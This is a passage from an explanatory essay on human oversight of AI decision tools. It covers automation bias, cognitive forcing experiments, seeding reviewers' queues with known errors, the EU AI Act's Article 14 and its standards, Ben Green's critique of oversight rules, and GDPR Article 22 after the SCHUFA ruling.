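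The meal experiment offered weak incentives. It paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, which rewards people for finding faults, whereas many offices reward speed.

Researchers plant a high proportion of errors in these experiments because they need enough of them to study. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), for instance, half of the eight tasks contained statements the AI had apparently made up. A suspicious reviewer does well in such an experiment but may do badly with a tool that is nearly always right.

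The estimates from the meal experiment illustrate this. Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, forcing improves overall accuracy when

19w > 5(1 − w)

which means when w is above about 21%. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, and the 5-point loss is uncertain, so 21% isn't a threshold to apply elsewhere. But a design that reduces over-reliance in an experiment full of errors could still make decisions worse in an office with few of them.

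Finally, some decisions can't be checked when they are made. A participant can look at the plate again or reread the minutes, but someone predicting whether a psychiatric patient will become violent next month has only the same uncertain evidence to consider, even after pausing to think.

### Someone with hundreds of cases a day

The meal experiment lasted about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, but a claims reviewer may see the same forcing screen hundreds of times a day for years. The clinicians in Birmingham who dismissed nearly 99% of allergy alerts show how routine an interruption can become. The meal and writing experiments were too short to show whether people would also come to treat forcing screens as routine.

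Forcing also takes time that such a reviewer may not have. Someone who handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A 30-second wait on each case would use nearly a third of that, or two and a half hours a day. In that time, the reviewer could study 15 cases for ten minutes each before seeing the AI's answer. It isn't known which would prevent more errors, but the second would at least produce 15 independent judgments to compare with the AI's.

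Reviewers who are short of time can also enter a placeholder. If nearly all claims are valid, a reviewer can type "approve" every time, look at the AI's answer and change the entry to match. The software would then record a first judgment that the reviewer never made. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, note that researchers have no simple way to assess whether a decision-maker is mentally engaged, and propose developing a questionnaire. A questionnaire could help in research, but reviewers who think their manager will read the answers have a reason to say they were concentrating.

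Participants in experiments usually have advantages that office workers may lack. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary listing four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The heart-sound physicians sat in a quiet room, could replay each recording as often as they liked, and had no manager to answer to if they disagreed. But they lacked accurate knowledge of the system, because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate.

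An agency learns more from a laboratory failure than from a success. If people with plenty of time and complete freedom to disagree don't benefit from judging first, hurried reviewers probably won't either, unless they have better information or learn from feedback. A success shows that a design can help attentive people for an hour, which is a reason to test it in the office.

### Planting known errors in the queue

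An agency can run such a test by adding cases with known errors to its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do something similar with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. For a decision tool, the procedure could be:

1. Experts choose closed cases and agree on the right answers without seeing what the tool recommended.
2. They give some of these cases a wrong recommendation, modelled on mistakes the tool has really made, and give others the right one.
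3. The software mixes the cases into the queue without marking them.
4. It records the reviewer's decision but blocks it from taking effect, so no real person is wrongly refused.
5. The reviewer then learns that the case was a test and sees the right answer.

The experiment must include cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, and only those cases would reveal the under-reliance. With both kinds of case, researchers can directly measure how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones, which an override rate can't show.

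Seeded cases estimate how often a reviewer would notice the AI's errors, whereas audits of the AI estimate how often it is wrong. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for such audits by a scholar named Price, in which experts would spot-check medical AI in use or audit random samples. An agency needs both figures to know how many errors reach the public. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, about 8 wrong outputs in every 1,000 get through.

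Planted errors can give a precise estimate of a group's detection rate within a few weeks, but not of one person's. If each reviewer handles 300 cases a day and 1% contain planted errors, each sees three a day, or about 50 in 17 working days. A reviewer who caught 30 of those 50 would have a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which is too imprecise for ranking staff. Twenty reviewers would see about 1,000 planted errors in the same period, enough to estimate the group's rate to within about 3 points if the reviewers are reasonably alike.

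A trial inside an agency would test cognitive forcing much better than another hour-long laboratory study. The agency could randomly assign some reviewers to judge first and others to see the recommendation immediately, then compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct recommendations it rejected and how long it spent on each case. Running the trial for several months would show whether any benefit lasted after the novelty wore off.

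Adding test errors may make reviewers more alert than usual. If the tool is normally wrong in 1% of cases, adding another 1% as tests doubles the number of errors they see. Reviewers may also learn to recognise test cases by their old dates or unfamiliar case numbers. Managers could use the scores to punish individuals, which would give reviewers a reason to reject anything that looked like a test.

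Planted errors also have to be of a kind somebody already knows about. If they are scattered through the queue, they test whether reviewers catch isolated mistakes, but not whether anyone would notice that the tool itself had begun to fail, as the heart-sound AI did. To test that, an agency would have to plant a run of related errors, for example in every case from one clinic over a week, and measure how long it took somebody to report the problem.

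## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to design for human oversight

Agencies can choose whether to plant known errors in their reviewers' work, but companies that sell AI tools in the European Union for hiring, credit, benefits and similar decisions will soon have a legal duty to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty is in Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), countries including Argentina and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

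### Which systems, and from when

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, migration and the courts.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt a tool from that classification. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that the drafts treat tools that score, rank or shortlist job candidates as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative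 interpretation of the Act.

Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, can exempt a listed system if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this exception because people may over-rely on a tool that is only meant to support them, and because providers decide for themselves whether it applies. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a typical applicant-ranking tool wouldn't qualify.

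The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The amendments appear to have left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes.

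Under the amending law, a vendor that lawfully puts a particular model of a tool on the market before the duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This spares vendors from rebuilding existing products, but it could discourage them from improving a screen that encourages over-reliance, if a regulator might treat the new screen as a significant change.

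The Commission may limit Article 14 and related requirements for some regulated products where safety law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

### What Article 14 says

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which means a year-end audit alone would not be enough.

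Under the second paragraph, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A recruiter who approves a ranking without reading any applications is arguably misusing the tool, and a vendor would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable after decades of research on automation bias.

The third paragraph divides responsibility for oversight measures between providers and *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor could build in a button for rejecting a ranking and tell employers how much training recruiters need before they use the system.

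The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
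- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The last paragraph of Article 14 is the only one that prescribes a specific procedure. It applies just to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

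The value of the second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each checker would accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 9%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will accept 30%, and the second check adds nothing. Requiring people to verify matches separately should stop one from copying the other, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

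The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception might be justified at a border post with one officer on duty at night. But in these fields a false match could lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country, so the exception can remove the check where an error would do the most harm.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

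A hypothetical hiring tool can illustrate what the general clauses mean for a designer. It scores 200 job applicants from 0 to 100, sorts them, and suggests ten for interview, and a recruiter makes the final selection. Nobody has published an official ruling on such a design, so the following is an interpretation of the Act's text.

| Design choice | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the recruiter interview someone ranked 150th | Required | Overseers must be able to override the output. |
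| Explaining what a score of 82 means, and which applicants the tool often misjudges | Required | Overseers must understand its limits and interpret its output. |
| Letting the recruiter stop using the tool | Required | Overseers must be able to disregard or stop it. |
| Emailing rejections to low-ranked applicants automatically | Arguably forbidden | Nobody can intervene before the email goes out. |
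| Hiding everyone below the top 20 | Arguably forbidden | The recruiter can't disagree about applicants who don't appear. |
| Requiring a manager's approval for every override | Arguably forbidden | The recruiter may lack the power to decide. |
| Showing the ranking before the recruiter reads any applications | Left open | The article doesn't regulate the order. |
| Ticking the top ten in advance | Left open | The article doesn't mention defaults. |
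| Requiring a written reason only for overrides | Left open | The article doesn't say how easy an override must be. |

A vendor could contest the "arguably forbidden" entries. It might argue that an employer can still reverse an automatic rejection by inviting the applicant later, although that means little if nobody looks at the rejected applications. It could also argue that the employer has assigned oversight to the manager, so the manager's approval is itself the power to override.

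The Act leaves open the design choices that earlier experiments and field studies found to matter most. A lawyer could argue that pre-ticked boxes make oversight less "effective" and so breach the first paragraph, but the clause on automation bias requires only that people can remain aware of it. On a narrow reading, a vendor could pre-tick the top ten applicants and still comply with that clause by adding a warning that people tend to trust computers too much.

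### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, see a considerable risk that vendors will read the clause in this way. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Commission included automation bias in its first draft in 2021. The legislative history barely explains why the lawmakers chose to mention this bias in particular.

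Their main objection is that knowing about a bias may not reduce it. The flight-simulator experiments support this, since reminders to verify didn't help and training about the errors helped only partly. Some measures that do reduce over-reliance, such as giving staff fewer cases, don't make anyone more aware of it. A law about awareness may therefore miss some of the best remedies.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The awareness clause binds the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. But tiredness, workload, training and workplace culture also affect automation bias, and the deployer controls most of these. If an employer gives a recruiter four hours to review 500 applications, the recruiter has under 30 seconds for each, however well the provider designed the screen.

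Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read it together with Article 14, which would also require employers to address the causes of that bias that they control. If courts accept this reading, an employer could hardly claim that 30 seconds per application was adequate "support".

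The third difficulty is enforcement. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to prove bias, because a careful recruiter can also make a mistake. An authority would usually need many decisions, or an expensive reconstruction of the office's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the authority to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, whether time stamps show approvals too quick for anyone to have read the files.

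Vendors could also argue that "enable" sets a low standard, and that supplying the information is enough to enable awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that this would make the word "effectively" in the first paragraph meaningless. The 2026 amendments give their reply some further support. When lawmakers rewrote Article 4, which covers staff's general knowledge of AI, they specified that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual has a particular level of knowledge. They added no such disclaimer to Article 14.

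Even with good records, an authority may not know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool's vendor promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which breaks the vendor's rule. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

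The small numbers make this example even less conclusive. One more woman would have made the rates equal, so no result between 75% and 100% was possible. The same rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be much stronger evidence of a problem, though still not proof of unlawful discrimination. A recruiter who sees only one vacancy at a time may never see enough cases to notice such a problem.

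A duty to counter automation bias could also lead people to rely on a tool too little. A vendor worried about fines might display so many warnings about its tool's rankings that recruiters begin to ignore good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human errors to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Applicants who lose an interview because a recruiter wrongly overrode the tool could reasonably object to that choice.

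### The European standard

Technical standards could settle some of what Article 14 leaves open. The EU has asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write *harmonised standards* for the Act. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that any company following it meets the requirements it covers, which gives vendors a strong incentive to follow it.

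The original plan was to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together in EN 18229-1, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described in February. The standards bodies have since split the project. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, and EN 18229-1 covers only logging.

The contents list of the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute, shows that the draft is much more detailed than the law. It has separate clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do when they are overloaded, and how to provide functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For biometric identification, another clause covers technically preventing the release of matches that nobody has reviewed, which would make the software enforce the two-person rule.

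The draft also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. If the final version requires vendors to measure how often trained users accept wrong outputs, it will partly answer Laux and Ruschemeier, who want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but expect European lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too costly to require for every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper, but it could show only that a vendor had used recommended measures, and experiments on cognitive forcing have shown that plausible measures can be unreliable.

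Employers would still have to repeat the vendor's test in their own offices, because recruiters may catch fewer errors under a real workload.

The German public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The Luxembourg government's quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists all three parts of EN 18229 as under development. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that AI Act standards can skip the usual formal vote if the consultation goes well. They would then deal with the comments in the next version. Skipping the vote should help vendors prepare before December 2027, but the first version could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. Meanwhile, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight.

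### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that better-drafted oversight rules would still not address the main problem. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He cites research suggesting that people can't reliably provide the oversight expected of them, such as noticing and correcting a tool's errors. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing out that a person will make the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and its vendor can blame that person, who becomes the moral crumple zone described earlier.

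Green therefore wants institutions to justify a tool before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. For Poland's jobseeker profiles, the ministry would have had to show in advance that the profiles helped people and that counsellors with a few minutes per interview could correct the wrong ones.

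The first step of the argument is well supported for some tools but not all. In the child-protection trial described earlier, workers who used an algorithm did better than the researchers thought the algorithm would have done alone. This is a reason to require evidence for each tool, as Green proposes, rather than assume that oversight always fails.

The second step is harder to prove. Officials in Poland and Nevada answered concerns by saying that a person makes the decision, which fits Green's account. But that doesn't show they would have abandoned or improved their tools if they couldn't have said this. Some agencies might have fully automated the decision instead.

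The main reply to Green is that oversight is one of several safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. VDE, a German engineering association, also describes oversight as one control within the provider's wider risk management. The commentary on medical AI summarised by Duke Health recommends building oversight into every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

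On this view, a reviewer can be useful without being very good. If testing cuts a tool's error rate from 10% to 2%, and a reviewer catches half of the remaining errors, the final error rate is 1%. Green's opponents can fairly say that critics shouldn't judge the reviewer as the only protection.

But the reply assumes that the reviewer does more good than harm, which the earlier calculations show isn't guaranteed with an accurate tool. It also assumes that the vendor tests as thoroughly as it would without a reviewer to catch mistakes. If the vendor relied on the reviewer and stopped testing at a 6% error rate, 3% of decisions would still be wrong after review, which is worse than a well-tested tool with no reviewer.

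The Act includes something like Green's first stage. Before using most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight arrangements. But they don't have to show that the arrangements work or get public approval, and most private employers don't have to make the assessment. The vendor of a hiring tool also checks its own compliance, because only biometric systems in Annex III can currently require an outside assessor.

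### When human involvement counts under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that can't use an exception therefore has a reason to claim that an employee made the decision.

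European data-protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the company hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

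The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score predicting whether a person would repay a loan, and a bank used it to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, possibly neither company would have been responsible, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank might not have been able to explain the score.

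Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make what the GDPR counts as automated decisions. In their view, the test after SCHUFA is how decisive the score was, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. An employer might give recruiters full training and an override button, yet over two years the recruiters might interview only people from the tool's top ten. An applicant ranked 150th could then argue that the ranking itself was an automated decision.

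On this reading, a decision can also count as automated even when relying on the tool is reasonable. A recruiter might have good reasons to follow a tool that is right 99% of the time, but the outcome would still depend on the score. A low override rate can therefore be evidence of an automated decision without being evidence of automation bias. It is still unclear how low the rate would have to be, because the Court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score.

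The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and design its oversight accordingly. Its example is the police in Durham, England, where officers decided whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme but often followed a risk score. The EDPS doesn't present this advice as a legal interpretation.

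Article 22 of the GDPR already protects job applicants, more than a year before Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to hiring tools. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them as still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.
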